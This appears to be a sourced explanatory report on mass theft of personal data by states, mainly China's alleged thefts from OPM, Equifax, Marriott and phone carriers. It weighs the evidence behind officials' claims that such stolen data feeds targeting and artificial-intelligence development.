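# Mass theft of personal data by states and its use in artificial intelligence

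## What is mass personal data theft by states, and why would AI change its value?

Mass personal data theft by states is the unauthorized copying of records about a large part of a population from computer networks, by a government or by hackers who work for one. Security specialists call this copying exfiltration. The best-known victims are American. In February 2020 the US Justice Department announced charges against four members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, for breaking into the credit-reporting agency Equifax. In *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, Barr also blamed China for thefts from the health insurer Anthem, the hotel chain Marriott and the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the US government's staff records. China's Foreign Ministry replied that China "never engages" in cybertheft and is itself a victim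 of it, as DW reported in *US charges 4 Chinese military 'hackers'* (2020).

Intelligence services have long kept files on foreign officials, but the newer thefts cover far more people. The Equifax records covered nearly half of all Americans, most of whom know nothing a foreign service would want. For years such a theft seemed hardly worth the effort, because somebody would have to search the records for the few useful people. Officials now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) can find them, and that the records also help to build AI.

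Bulk personal data means records about people who are named or can be identified, covering a large share of a population or a whole workforce. This includes much data that looks anonymous. A phone's advertising identifier has no name attached, but location records linked to it can reveal the owner's identity by showing where the phone is at night and during working hours. Journalists once obtained 3.6 billion location points from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data about people who are not its customers. They used these to build movement profiles of tens of thousands of military and national security officials, and worked out their names, homes, education, family situations and hobbies.

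The Department of Justice, in *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), used that case to justify a rule limiting transfers of Americans' data to certain foreign countries. The rule's category of "bulk U.S. sensitive personal data" is narrower than the everyday idea. It covers personal identifiers, precise location, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, genetic and related biological data, financial data and health data. The department saw a danger in government-related data at any volume, since data from a few phones can reveal an undisclosed intelligence site.

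### Four ways to get the data

Hacking means entering a network without permission and copying what is there. According to Barr, the Equifax hackers got in through a flaw in the company's website for handling disputes. They spent weeks exploring the network, planting malicious software and stealing login credentials. Then they took the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of nearly 150 million people, and at least 10 million driver's licence numbers. They also took Equifax's database designs, which prosecutors treated as trade secrets.

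Buying personal data requires no intrusion. The magazine WIRED bought advertising and location data on phones in Germany from an American broker. The data contained 38,474 signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base, where the US reportedly stores nuclear weapons. Buyers can turn to the black market too. The Department of Justice also cites researchers who monitored illegal services that pay insiders at Chinese technology and telecoms companies for access, then sell anyone lookups of call records, bank accounts and hotel bookings. Most of the people exposed are presumably Chinese.

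Under legal compulsion, a state orders a company to hand over the data it holds. Leland Miller, in *On Chinese Data Dominance and the Weaponization of Data Against American Citizens* (2026), told a Senate committee that three Chinese laws together oblige any Chinese company to give the state its data on demand and in secret, with no independent court able to refuse. This power covers foreigners' data when a Chinese firm runs the app or makes the connected car they use. It is not clear from the laws how often Beijing uses this power, and Nigel Cory, a consultant on technology policy, pointed out at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026) that no transparency requirement would let outsiders know when such access occurs.

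Interception is the copying of data on its way from one place to another. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that China siphons off data as it crosses Chinese telecommunications infrastructure around the world. Encryption protects much of this traffic for now, but a collector can store the encrypted data and wait for quantum computers that can decrypt it, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". Medical and financial histories are worth storing because they stay sensitive for a lifetime. In practice, interception and hacking overlap. In the campaign called Salt Typhoon, Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into American phone carriers and reached call records, which show who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not the content.

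Mass theft covers hacking, and interception without anyone's consent. Buying data or compelling its disclosure is often lawful where it happens, but both belong to the subject because a state can combine data it bought or demanded with data it stole. Suppose a purchased location trail shows a phone leaving a military base every evening for the same house. A stolen customer file supplies the name of the person who lives there, and a stolen insurance file lists that person's illnesses. Neither the broker's data nor the insurer's would have singled that person out on its own. Miller concludes more generally that a dataset may have no national security value when a state collects it, but may gain that value when the state combines it with other data. An organisation deciding how well to guard its records therefore cannot judge the danger from those records alone.

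### Why size used to be a protection

Miller argues that, until recently, bulk data was "too voluminous for any human analyst to use". Discussing the Marriott theft, Just Security's *Weapons of Mass Consumerism* similarly argues that even a powerful surveillance state could not feasibly monitor hundreds of millions of people as they moved around foreign countries.

An analyst who spent one minute on each of 150 million records would need 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 years of full-time work. A large state could hire 1,250 people and finish in a year. But most of the value lies in comparing the records with other files, which a state could not do by hand. Checking each record against every entry in a second file of 20 million people would take three quadrillion comparisons.

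Ordinary software solved part of this problem long before the current wave of AI. If both files contain Social Security numbers, a database can match them. So the claim that AI removes the old limit is too broad, and it helps to divide the analyst's work into separate tasks.

Computers have long been able to search for an exact name or number. Newer systems let an analyst ask a question in ordinary language, and can search free text, photographs and foreign-language documents, where exact matching is of little use. Record linkage means deciding which records in different datasets belong to the same person. It is easy when the records share an identifying number, and hard when they have misspelt names and old addresses, though statistical methods help in those cases. Language models changed summarising more than the other tasks, and it is where software comes closest to replacing a human reader.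 Software can now turn a hundred scattered entries about one person into a readable paragraph, and do the same for a million more people. Prediction means estimating something the records do not contain, such as whether a diplomat is really an intelligence officer. It is potentially the most valuable task, but confident errors are hardest to notice here because the file has no entry to check them against.

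Joseph Lin, chief executive of the company Twenty, told the Commission's hearing that data which once sat unused "can now be fused, searched, modeled, and operationalized". In his account, phone metadata shows who associates with whom, location data shows habits of movement, and health, money and family records show where a person is vulnerable. These descriptions are reasonable. To show that the problem was more than theoretical, Lin cited public reporting on how Israel tracked and struck Iranian leaders by combining intelligence collection, hacking and data analysis. This example supports the view that a capable state can use data this way, but it does not establish whether China has done so with stolen files on Americans, or how much of the Israeli success came from bulk data and how much from intelligence gathered on particular men.

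Lohn added that AI also increases the supply of data to steal. Twenty years ago, far less was online. People now confide in AI systems as they would in a therapist, and companies are digitizing their working routines so that AI agents can carry them out. A thief today may find more intimate material than the hackers of 2015 could have, whatever software is used to search it.

### Training a model and running one

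Much public discussion treats "feeding data to AI" as a single act. It is at least two, and they have different consequences.

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, which researchers call weights. A bank's credit score makes a small example. Suppose the bank estimates a customer's risk of default like this:

risk = (a × debts) + (b × missed payments) − (c × years in the same job)

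Training finds good values for the weights a, b and c. The bank takes past customers whose outcomes it knows, computes a score for each, compares the score with what happened, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. The past customers' records are the training data. Once the weights are fixed, the bank could delete these records and the score would work as before.

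Running the model is a separate step. The bank enters a new applicant's figures and gets a number out. This does not change the weights, so the applicant's figures are not stored in them.

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, works on the same principle with billions of weights or more. Its developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous general collection (pre-training), then train it further on smaller, chosen data (fine-tuning). A user supplies text, and the model generates more text in response, such as a summary or an answer. The supplied text does not change the weights unless a developer later adds it to the training data.

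An analyst who wants a summary of each of a million stolen files can run them one by one through an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own machines. Somebody else built that model from other data, so the theft added nothing to it, but each summary depends entirely on the stolen file. If a developer instead mixes the million files into pre-training, the files slightly change the model's weights, along with a vastly larger body of other text. Models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, but nobody could count on this one to return a particular person's address, so it would be a bad substitute for the original database when looking people up.

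Some uses involve both steps. Suppose an intelligence service has identified 500 foreign spies over the years and holds stolen travel and career records on them and on millions of other people. It could train a small model on the records of the 500 spies and a sample of ordinary officials, then run it on everyone else's. The stolen records would serve as both training data and input. The service would also need the list of known spies, which is scarce and which stolen hotel bookings don't provide.

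### The official claim and how to test it

Barr made the best-known version of this argument when he announced the Equifax charges. He said that the stolen data has economic value and that such thefts "can feed" both Chinese work on AI tools and the making of "intelligence targeting packages". Using the data to build AI tools would ordinarily mean training on it. The targeting packages are dossiers on people, and Barr did not say that AI has any part in making them; clerks could compile them using a database. By saying "can", he also claimed only that these uses were possible. The charges he described were conspiracy to hack Equifax, economic espionage, damage to computers and wire fraud, and none of them depends on whether an AI developer ever received the data.

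Others have since broadened the claim. In a 2020 assessment quoted in the Department of Justice's rule, the US National Intelligence Council expected that foreign personal data and AI-driven analysis would let China automatically choose people abroad "to target with propaganda or censorship". Lin (2026) testified in writing that China acquires data to support AI development and military capabilities as well as for espionage. The argument is still current in Washington, where the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November, has a chapter titled "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize".

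Together, these statements suggest three uses for the data. One is targeting, which in the case of Barr's dossiers means choosing particular people for surveillance, recruitment, coercion or attack. Targeting needs reasonably recent records that identify people and can be joined to other records. A convincing demonstration would be a documented operation, or a test in which a search of joined records finds the right people without too many false positives (people wrongly flagged).

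Influence and deception include both covert campaigns to change what people believe or do and messages written to trick one person. A passport number helps little with either, because the operator needs a way to reach people and some knowledge of what would persuade them. Proof that personal data helps has to come from people's reactions, by showing that a tailored message works better than a generic one sent to similar people.

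Names and identity numbers are mostly useless for training a model. Developers want large amounts of varied data that resembles the task the model will face. They can test whether data helps by comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it. Even a clear improvement would not show whether any Chinese developer had received stolen records, which would have to be established through documents and witnesses. Similarly, proof that call records had exposed a spy would not show whether those records improve a language model.

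The evidence on all three uses varies greatly in strength. Documents or experiments show some things directly. WIRED's purchase shows that a buyer can follow phones around a nuclear base, though the buyer in that case was a magazine rather than a state. Other claims, including Barr's, are assertions by officials, sometimes based on classified material that outsiders cannot check. Testimony from outside experts deserves the same caution when they don't provide the underlying evidence. At the Commission's hearing, for example, Lin said that China was "undoubtedly" gathering genetic data to target people at the genetic level. Lohn, who said the subject was outside his expertise, passed on the view of a colleague, Steph Batalis, that targeted bioweapons are not a real risk here. She was concerned instead that a relative's DNA could identify a soldier who needs to stay anonymous.

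Other uses are technically possible, but nobody has observed them. The Just Security commentary offers several for the Marriott data, from unmasking spies to aiming disinformation at voters. It also suggests that Beijing may have taken the records without knowing what it wanted them for, in the hope that later machine learning would make them useful. If so, years without a visible result would be weak evidence against the claim, though they would not support it either.

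## Which thefts are documented, and how strong is the evidence?

Attribution is the judgement that a particular state or group carried out an intrusion. In the main cases, its public basis ranges from indictments of named officers to nothing at all.

| When | Victim | People affected | Kinds of data | Alleged culprit | Public basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Office of Personnel Management | 21.5 million; 5.6 million (fingerprints) | Relatives, foreign contacts, debts, health, fingerprints | China | Officials' statements |
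| 2014–15 | Anthem | About 79 million | Names, birth dates, Social Security numbers, income | A hacking group in China; later, the Chinese state | Indictment for the group; Barr's statement for the state |
| 2014–18 | Marriott | Up to 383 million guest records | Stays, contact details, passport numbers | China | Officials' statements and press sources |
| 2017 | Equifax | About 147 million | Names, birth dates, Social Security numbers | PLA | Indictment of four officers |
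| 2014 | Yahoo | At least 500 million accounts | Email account details, scrambled passwords | Russia's security service and hired criminals | Indictment and one guilty plea |
| From 2019 | Phone carriers ("Salt Typhoon") | "Well over a million" Americans | Call records; some calls and texts | China | Advisory by agencies of 13 countries; US sanctions |
| 2022 | Ukrainian government systems | No reliable count | Health records and other state data | Russian military intelligence | Indictment |
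| 2025–26 | Defense Manpower Data Center | 2.76 million living, 294,000 dead | Social Security numbers, job specialties | Nobody named | None |
| 2026 | FBI jobs portal | Probably most of about 38,000 staff, plus applicants | Addresses, assignments, medical details | ShinyHunters, a criminal group | The group's own claim; arrests |

An indictment is the most detailed kind of public accusation in the table. To get one, US prosecutors must show a grand jury probable cause to believe the accused committed the crime. The grand jury is a panel of citizens who hear no defence. Prosecutors have to give names, dates and methods, which makes a false claim easier to expose. But probable cause is a much lower standard than proof at trial, and the officers charged over Equifax live in a country with no extradition treaty with the US, so a defence lawyer will probably never test the evidence against them.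 Readers have to take more on trust when officials make an accusation without bringing charges, and still more when unnamed officials brief the press.

### The thefts blamed on China before 2019

The theft from the Office of Personnel Management covered fewer people than those from Anthem, Marriott and Equifax, but its files were the most revealing. Americans who need a security clearance fill in a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages about their relatives, foreign contacts, past addresses, debts and drug use. The agency announced in July 2015 that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for a check, and most of the others were applicants' spouses or partners. The agency later said the hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. Because fingerprints don't change, they could expose an officer who travels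 under a false name.

The hackers logged in with credentials stolen from a contractor, according to a 2016 report by the majority staff of the House oversight committee. The agency had found one intruder in March 2014 and was secretly monitoring that intruder when a second entered in May. The second stayed in the network after staff removed the first, and took the background files that summer. Staff did not discover the second intrusion until April 2015.

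James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect in June 2015 and added that American spies would not have hesitated to do the same. Barr stated China's guilt as fact in 2020. Neither published the evidence. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in December 2015 that a Chinese investigation had found an ordinary crime, not a state operation, but it gave no names that outsiders could check. The public therefore has mostly conflicting claims from two governments about the theft with the most obvious intelligence value.

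Security researchers also linked the case to the one at Anthem, partly because a family of malicious software called Sakula turned up in both. The FBI arrested a Chinese man in 2017, and he later pleaded guilty in a case about supplying Sakula, although the charges concerned other companies. Shared tools suggest a common team or supplier, but they can't establish who gave the orders, because hackers buy, copy and lend software.

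The intrusion at the health insurer Anthem began when an employee of a subsidiary opened a phishing email, a message written to trick the reader into running malicious software. The company lost identity and employment records on about 79 million people, but found no sign that the hackers had taken medical claims. In 2019 US prosecutors charged a Chinese man, Fujie Wang, and an unnamed accomplice. They said the two belonged to a hacking group based in China, which packed the data into encrypted archives and sent it to China through a chain of other computers. The indictment supports officials' claim that the hackers were based in China, but it did not allege that they worked for the Chinese government, a claim Attorney General William Barr added the following year.

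Hackers had been inside the reservation system of the Starwood hotel chain since 2014, two years before Marriott bought the company. They had planted a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider control a server through a web page. Marriott found them in September 2018. It first estimated that up to 500 million guests were affected, then cut the figure to at most 383 million records. The number of people is lower because frequent guests had several records each. The files included about 5.25 million unencrypted passport numbers and some 20 million encrypted ones. Of the four attributions to China, this one has the weakest public evidence. Unnamed officials first made it to reporters, the secretary of state and then Barr repeated it, and no known indictment followed.

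Equifax is the best documented case. The dispute website described earlier ran on Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. The software's maintainers had published a fix for the flaw in March 2017, but Equifax had not installed it when the hackers broke in that May. The hackers' searches went unnoticed until late July because an expired digital certificate had disabled the equipment that inspected encrypted traffic. Prosecutors said the hackers routed their connections through 34 servers in nearly 20 countries to hide their location, and that the four accused officers belonged to a PLA research institute. According to Equifax's later settlement with US regulators, the breach affected about 147 million people.

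None of these four collections is publicly known to have been offered for sale. A criminal holding 147 million Social Security numbers could make money by selling them, and data from large criminal thefts usually appears on the market eventually. The lack of a known sale is therefore consistent with a holder who wants the records for another purpose, but this evidence is indirect. It can't identify the state, and criminals also trade privately. Many of the same names and numbers have also leaked from other companies, so a Social Security number on a criminal forum rarely shows which theft it came from.

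### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for the hackers who broke into the phone and internet carriers, and their intrusions became public in 2024. The main official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a technical advisory that intelligence and security agencies from 13 countries signed that August. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian networks, and the FBI is the federal police force.

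The hackers mainly went after routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks. They got in through publicly known flaws that the owners had not fixed. One flaw on the agencies' list dates from 2018. The agencies had not seen them use a zero-day, a flaw that the manufacturer does not yet know about. Where a router still had a weak password, such as the manufacturer's name, the hackers could log in with it.

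Once the hackers controlled a router, they looked for administrators' passwords. They set the router to record login traffic, and in at least one case the key protecting that traffic was stored in the router's settings in an easily reversible form. Anyone who copied both the traffic and the key could decrypt the logins. The hackers then created accounts, added their own addresses to the lists of addresses allowed to connect, and moved into other companies' networks over the private links that carriers trust, so even an organisation of no intelligence interest could be useful as a route to another.

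Once inside a carrier, the hackers could mirror traffic, sending themselves a copy of whatever crossed the router. They also sought stored data, including subscriber details, customer records and the content of communications. They took the data out through the direct connections between carriers, where heavy traffic helped hide the transfers, and often deleted the logs afterwards. The agencies still call the first point of entry a "critical information gap", and missing logs are also one reason nobody can give an exact count of victims.

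The agencies link the operation to at least three Chinese companies: Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. They write that these firms supply cyber products and services to units of the PLA and to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. The US Treasury had sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe in January 2025. The advisory gives extensive technical detail on what the hackers did to routers, but very little on how investigators traced the work to these firms. The signatures of 13 countries show that governments with different relations to Beijing were willing to make the accusation publicly, but they do not amount to 13 separate investigations, because allies share intelligence.

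China rejects the accusation. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said the US had produced no "conclusive and reliable evidence" of a link to the Chinese government, according to Newswav's *Chinese cyberattacks keep hitting the US*. Chinese officials have also reportedly accused American firms of fabricating evidence to frame China (Nusca, 2025, *‘Salt Typhoon’ Chinese hacking campaign spreads to hundreds of firms*).

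Accounts also differ on dates and names. FBI officials say the campaign began in 2019, while the advisory covers activity since at least 2021. Both dates may be right, because the agencies that issued the advisory say the activity they describe only partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon.

### How many people's call records?

In December 2024 a senior US official said that hackers had taken metadata, which includes call records, on a large number of Americans. Asked whether that could include everyone, the official said the government did not believe every mobile phone in the country was affected, according to The Nightly's *'Large number' of Americans' metadata stolen by Chinese, senior official confirms*. Around then, NBC News put the number at more than a million people, most of them in the Washington area. PhoneArena's *AT&T and Verizon are withholding crucial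 information from over a million customers*, citing NBC, said that AT&T and Verizon had warned only the much smaller group whose calls or texts the hackers had heard or read.

The figure was less clear by the following August. Nusca wrote of more than a million call records, but someone who makes or receives ten calls and texts a day generates 3,650 records in a year, so fewer than 300 such people could generate a million in that time. Digital Watch's *FBI says China's Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans' data* cited senior FBI officials for a figure of "millions" of people.

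The largest claim appeared in September 2025 in The New York Times' *‘Unrestrained’ Chinese cyberattackers may have stolen data from almost every American*, which cited officials. Cynthia Kaiser, who had overseen investigations into the hacking as a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said she could not imagine that any American was spared, "given the breadth of the campaign". This is an inference from how many networks the hackers entered. Neither she nor the other officials described a stolen file containing data on 300 million people, and it was unclear whether the hackers wanted ordinary people's data or collected it by accident.

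Kaiser also said that earlier Chinese hacks were narrower and aimed at Westerners in security or other sensitive government work. The Office of Personnel Management breach fits that description, but the Equifax breach is hard to reconcile with it because most of the victims were ordinary people.

The most careful statement so far came in February 2026 from Michael Machtinger, the FBI's deputy assistant director for cyber intelligence. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026) quotes him as saying that Salt Typhoon had for certain stolen information from "well over a million Americans directly". The word "directly" may explain part of the gap between the figures. Every call record contains two telephone numbers, so the records of a million subscribers who each contacted 100 different numbers would include up to 100 million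 numbers, or fewer if some subscribers contacted the same ones. On this reading, many Americans could appear in the data even if the hackers never copied their own records. No official has published such a calculation, and Machtinger's figure remains the confirmed one.

The FBI notified at least 600 organisations that Salt Typhoon had shown interest in their systems, according to Defense One (2025), but this does not mean they all lost data. Digital Watch put the number of American organisations compromised at around 200, and the number of countries affected at 80 or more.

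In a notice quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025), the FBI said the hackers stole call logs, "a limited number of private communications", and some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The private communications belonged to prominent targets. Nusca counted more than 100 Americans whose calls and texts the hackers went after, including Donald Trump.

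The law enforcement directives may have been the most valuable of these items, though they were the smallest. They identify the lines a carrier must tap when a court approves a wiretap. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, told The Washington Post, in an account carried by the Daily Herald, that the hackers took some of these directives along with call records. He said this let them work out who was calling whom and whom the US suspected of spying. Such a list could be used to warn Chinese agents whose numbers were on it and reassure those whose numbers were missing, without AI or data on a million people.

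Machtinger said the data will "presumably" be "held in perpetuity by the Chinese government" and combined with whatever else it has stolen or will steal. He said the FBI does not know exactly what China intends to do with much of it, though he had no doubt that it could be used for surveillance and further hacking. His expectation is reasonable, since storage is cheap and intelligence services rarely throw files away, but he did not claim that anyone had seen such an archive.

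The campaign may not be over. At the same event, Machtinger called the threat "still very much ongoing" (CyberScoop, 2026), and Nextgov/FCW reported that nobody had confirmed the hackers were completely out of American networks. Senator Maria Cantwell complained that month that Verizon and AT&T were blocking the release of documents about the intrusions. Until such records are released, researchers outside government cannot independently check the number of victims.

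### The Pentagon and FBI breaches of 2026

The Defense Manpower Data Center holds more than 60 million personnel records for the US armed forces, covering serving troops, civilian staff, contractors, veterans and families. In September 2026 a defence official confirmed that "a small number of unauthorized users" had got into one of its systems between October 2025 and July 2026. The intrusion affected 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died, according to ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026). The exposed files contained names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and job specialties, according to Federal News Network's *More than 3 million people affected by military data breach* (2026).

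The intruders exploited a flaw in a file-sharing system, which the centre repaired after discovering it. Their access ended on 16 July, about nine months after it began, according to Cluley (2026) in *Pentagon personnel database breach exposes personal data of millions*. The three million records on the system were unencrypted, and the centre has not explained why. File-transfer tools are a common weak point because staff use them to send large datasets and then forget to delete the copies. One person who received a warning letter told Whittaker (2026, *What can we learn from the data breaches*) that they had retired from the Air Force in the early 2000s.

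Nobody has publicly said who did it. Nine months of quiet access, with no ransom demand and no known sale, could point to a foreign intelligence service or to a criminal who had not yet decided what to do with the data. Whittaker points out that criminals after money have attacked file-transfer tools before. The official's phrase "unauthorized users" could also include insiders. The official confirmed access to the files and said there was no evidence of misuse so far, whereas Whittaker and others describe the records as stolen. It is prudent to assume that the intruders copied what they could open, but the official did not say that they had.

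The lack of evidence of misuse is also less reassuring here than after an ordinary theft. The Pentagon is offering the people affected credit monitoring, which can detect a fraudulent loan but not a foreign intelligence service looking up which soldiers repair submarines.

In the FBI case, by contrast, the culprits identified themselves. On 22 September 2026 a criminal group called ShinyHunters said it had taken sensitive data on almost all FBI agents and on people who had applied to join the bureau. There was reason to doubt the claim at first, because the FBI had warned in May that the group exaggerates its thefts, and sometimes invents compromising material, to frighten victims into paying (Sherman, 2026, *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster*).

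The claim has held up fairly well since then. According to ABC News, the bureau told its staff that it was operating as if every employee's personal information had got out. It said that the affected system, the recruitment site FBIJobs.gov, was unclassified. But DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance* that journalists found the stolen data showed what people do at the bureau, including analysts who work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. Whittaker also reports details of blood and urine samples and psychiatric assessments, and expects the breach to affect most of the bureau's 38,000 personnel.

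The bureau's director, Kash Patel, said the theft took place on an outside vendor's platform. He announced an arrest on 9 October (ABC News, *FBI arrests suspect in ShinyHunters hack of the bureau's jobs portal*, 2026). The suspect was a Canadian cybersecurity executive, according to *Net Closes Around ShinyHunters with Another FBI Arrest* (Muncaster, 2026). Police had arrested a suspected leader of ShinyHunters the month before. None of these accounts connects the group to a government.

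Its motive is less clear. ShinyHunters usually wants money, but told reporters that this attack was not about money (Sabin, 2026, *FBI investigating claims that a major cybercrime group stole sensitive personnel data*). In its first message, the group said the hack was a response to false allegations in the FBI's May warning. After the first arrest, it called the hack a "marketing campaign" and said it would not publish the data (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ShinyHunters says it won’t publish FBI data*). That promise is unreliable because it comes from extortionists, and even if the leaders mean it, other members may have copies.

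Whittaker considers the Pentagon and FBI breaches almost certainly unrelated. A separate intrusion into an FBI surveillance system, also reported in 2026, is more relevant to theft by states. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* (2026) cited a Politico report that the FBI had classed the intrusion as a major incident, which legally requires it to brief Congress. The attribution to Chinese hackers rests on press reports.

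### How criminals' data can reach a state

Sherman's article on the FBI breach compares it to giving a foreign adversary "a gold mine". The comparison holds only if an adversary gets the data, and there are documented precedents for how that could happen.

A state can hire criminals to steal data. In March 2017 US prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and two criminal hackers over the 2014 theft of details of at least 500 million Yahoo email accounts. Prosecutors said the officers used the access to read the mail of Russian journalists and of Russian and American officials, while one of the hackers searched the same accounts for gift cards and credit card numbers. The other hacker, Karim Baratov, was living in Canada, so he was within reach of a US court. He pleaded guilty and admitted breaking into individual email accounts for the FSB. His plea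 is stronger evidence of a state working with criminals than an indictment alone, though it does not prove every detail of the Yahoo theft.

Criminals may also try to sell stolen data to a state. In 2024 hackers with no known state backing took call and text records covering nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers from an account the company kept with a cloud provider. They got far more records than officials have confirmed in the Salt Typhoon case. Fortune (2025) reported from an internal document that FBI leaders believed the stolen records included months of their own agents' call logs, and hurried to protect the identities of informants whom the logs might expose. Prosecutors told a court in 2025 that Cameron Wagenius, an American soldier who admitted illegally transferring confidential phone records, then tried to sell stolen information to what he believed was a foreign country's military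 intelligence service. They did not allege that he completed a sale.

An intelligence service often doesn't need any contact with the criminals to get stolen data. Once a file is on a public forum, the service can download it like anyone else. It could also hack the criminals and copy their files, though nobody has shown that this happened in these cases. Who broke in therefore matters less over time to a government whose staff are in a stolen file. The FBI has good reason to plan as if China and Russia will eventually have its personnel data, even though no public evidence shows that either has it now.

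### Russia, Iran and the United States

China dominates the list of documented thefts partly because it has taken so much data and partly because American agencies have published more about it than about other states. Other states have also collected personal data in bulk.

In January 2022, weeks before Russia's full invasion, hackers broke into dozens of Ukrainian government systems, including those of the state's portal for digital services and the motor insurance bureau. They defaced websites with a message telling Ukrainians that their personal data was now public and to expect the worst. They also ran a program that looked like ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, but that actually destroyed the files. US prosecutors later charged a civilian and five officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and said the group had stolen data from some of the systems,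 including patients' health records. There is no reliable public count of the people affected, and part of the aim was evidently to frighten them.

The alleged Russian officers offered the stolen data for sale online on the same day, perhaps to find buyers or to pass as ordinary criminals. This weakens the common assumption that stolen data offered for sale was taken by criminals. The absence of a sale may still suggest that a state was responsible, as with Equifax.

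Iran's best-known collector of personal data is a group that security companies call APT39. In 2019 the American firm FireEye described it as unusually interested in telecoms and travel companies. In September 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned the group and a company called Rana, which it identified as a front for Iran's intelligence ministry. According to the Treasury, the hackers had targeted Iranian dissidents and journalists as well as foreign travel companies. The attribution is official and fairly specific, but the total number of records taken is not public.

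The evidence about the United States comes from the collecting agency's own files. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large set of its internal documents. The Washington Post used them to report that the agency was gathering nearly five billion records a day on the locations of mobile phones around the world, largely by tapping the cables that connect phone networks. An official speaking with the agency's permission confirmed that the volumes were vast. No comparable set of documents about China's handling of the Equifax or Marriott records is public. US officials defend such collection as lawful foreign intelligence, but the foreigners whose phones are in the data have no say in it, just as Americans had no say in what happened to their credit files.

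China also accuses the United States of hacking. In 2022 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center said the National Security Agency had hacked Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, and had used access to Chinese telecoms operators to look up people in sensitive positions. In April 2025 police in the city of Harbin named three alleged American agents and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games, including the registration system that held athletes' personal details. The Chinese investigators published some technical findings, including the names of hacking tools. Several match tools from earlier leaks of the agency's material, but those leaks also gave other people access to the tools. The accusations are plausible, given what the Snowden documents show about American methods, but they remain official assertions by a party to the dispute,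 as do Barr's statements about Marriott and the Office of Personnel Management.

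## Who receives the stolen data, and is feeding AI the aim?

Public accounts of a data theft usually stop when the files leave the victim's network. In China's case, some stolen data can be traced further because US prosecutors have charged several contractors and internal files from Chinese companies have leaked.

### Agencies and contractors

Three parts of the Chinese state hack foreigners for information. The MSS spies abroad, hunts foreign spies at home and has its own provincial departments. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) runs the national police, and its foreign work mostly targets exiles, dissidents and fugitives. The PLA gathers military intelligence. In practice, their roles overlap. US prosecutors blame PLA officers for the Equifax theft, although credit files aren't specifically military. According to the 13-country advisory on Salt Typhoon, the companies involved supplied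 both the PLA and the MSS.

Contractors do much of the hacking. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against 12 people, most of them connected with i-Soon (formally Anxun Information Technology), a Chinese security company. Eight were i-Soon employees and two were MPS officers. Prosecutors said i-Soon sometimes broke into networks at the request of one of the two ministries, and at other times hacked on its own initiative and then sold or tried to sell the data to at least 43 MSS and MPS bureaus across China.

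i-Soon's prices give some idea of what the customers wanted. According to the Justice Department's indictment, they paid between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox, and more if they wanted i-Soon to analyse the contents. A buyer who pays by the inbox probably wants to read the mail of a particular person or office. Someone collecting text to train a language model would care about volume, and could get it far more cheaply. Prosecutors added that the bureaus sometimes operated independently of one another, so several could have bought similar material without any of them holding a complete set.

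The choice of victims supports the same conclusion. In a notice about the case, the Justice Department listed the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia, a Hong Kong newspaper and a religious leader living abroad. It said Beijing was interested in many of the victims because they had criticised it, and in some foreign ministries because they were in contact with the United States.

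A second case, announced the same day, involved a longer chain of sellers. Prosecutors accused Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai of breaking into American technology companies, defence contractors, health care systems and universities for profit. Zhou sold some of the data Yin had stolen through i-Soon, which sold mainly to the government. But prosecutors said "only some" of the pair's customers had connections to the Chinese government and military, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. A theft by Chinese hackers therefore does not prove that the Chinese state received the data.

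The FBI said this market encourages "indiscriminate" hacking and gives the government plausible deniability. Indiscriminate hacking makes intent hard to judge, because a contractor may copy a database simply because it was badly protected and then look for a buyer. In that case, the theft is weak evidence that anyone in Beijing wanted the contents.

### What the contractors' own files contain

In February 2024, a year before the charges, someone posted more than 500 of i-Soon's files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The files included staff chats, contracts and sales brochures. The Washington Post found a spreadsheet of 80 foreign targets that the company appeared to have breached. The spreadsheet listed 95.2 gigabytes of Indian immigration data, three terabytes of call logs from the South Korean carrier LG Uplus and 459 gigabytes of Taiwanese road-mapping data.

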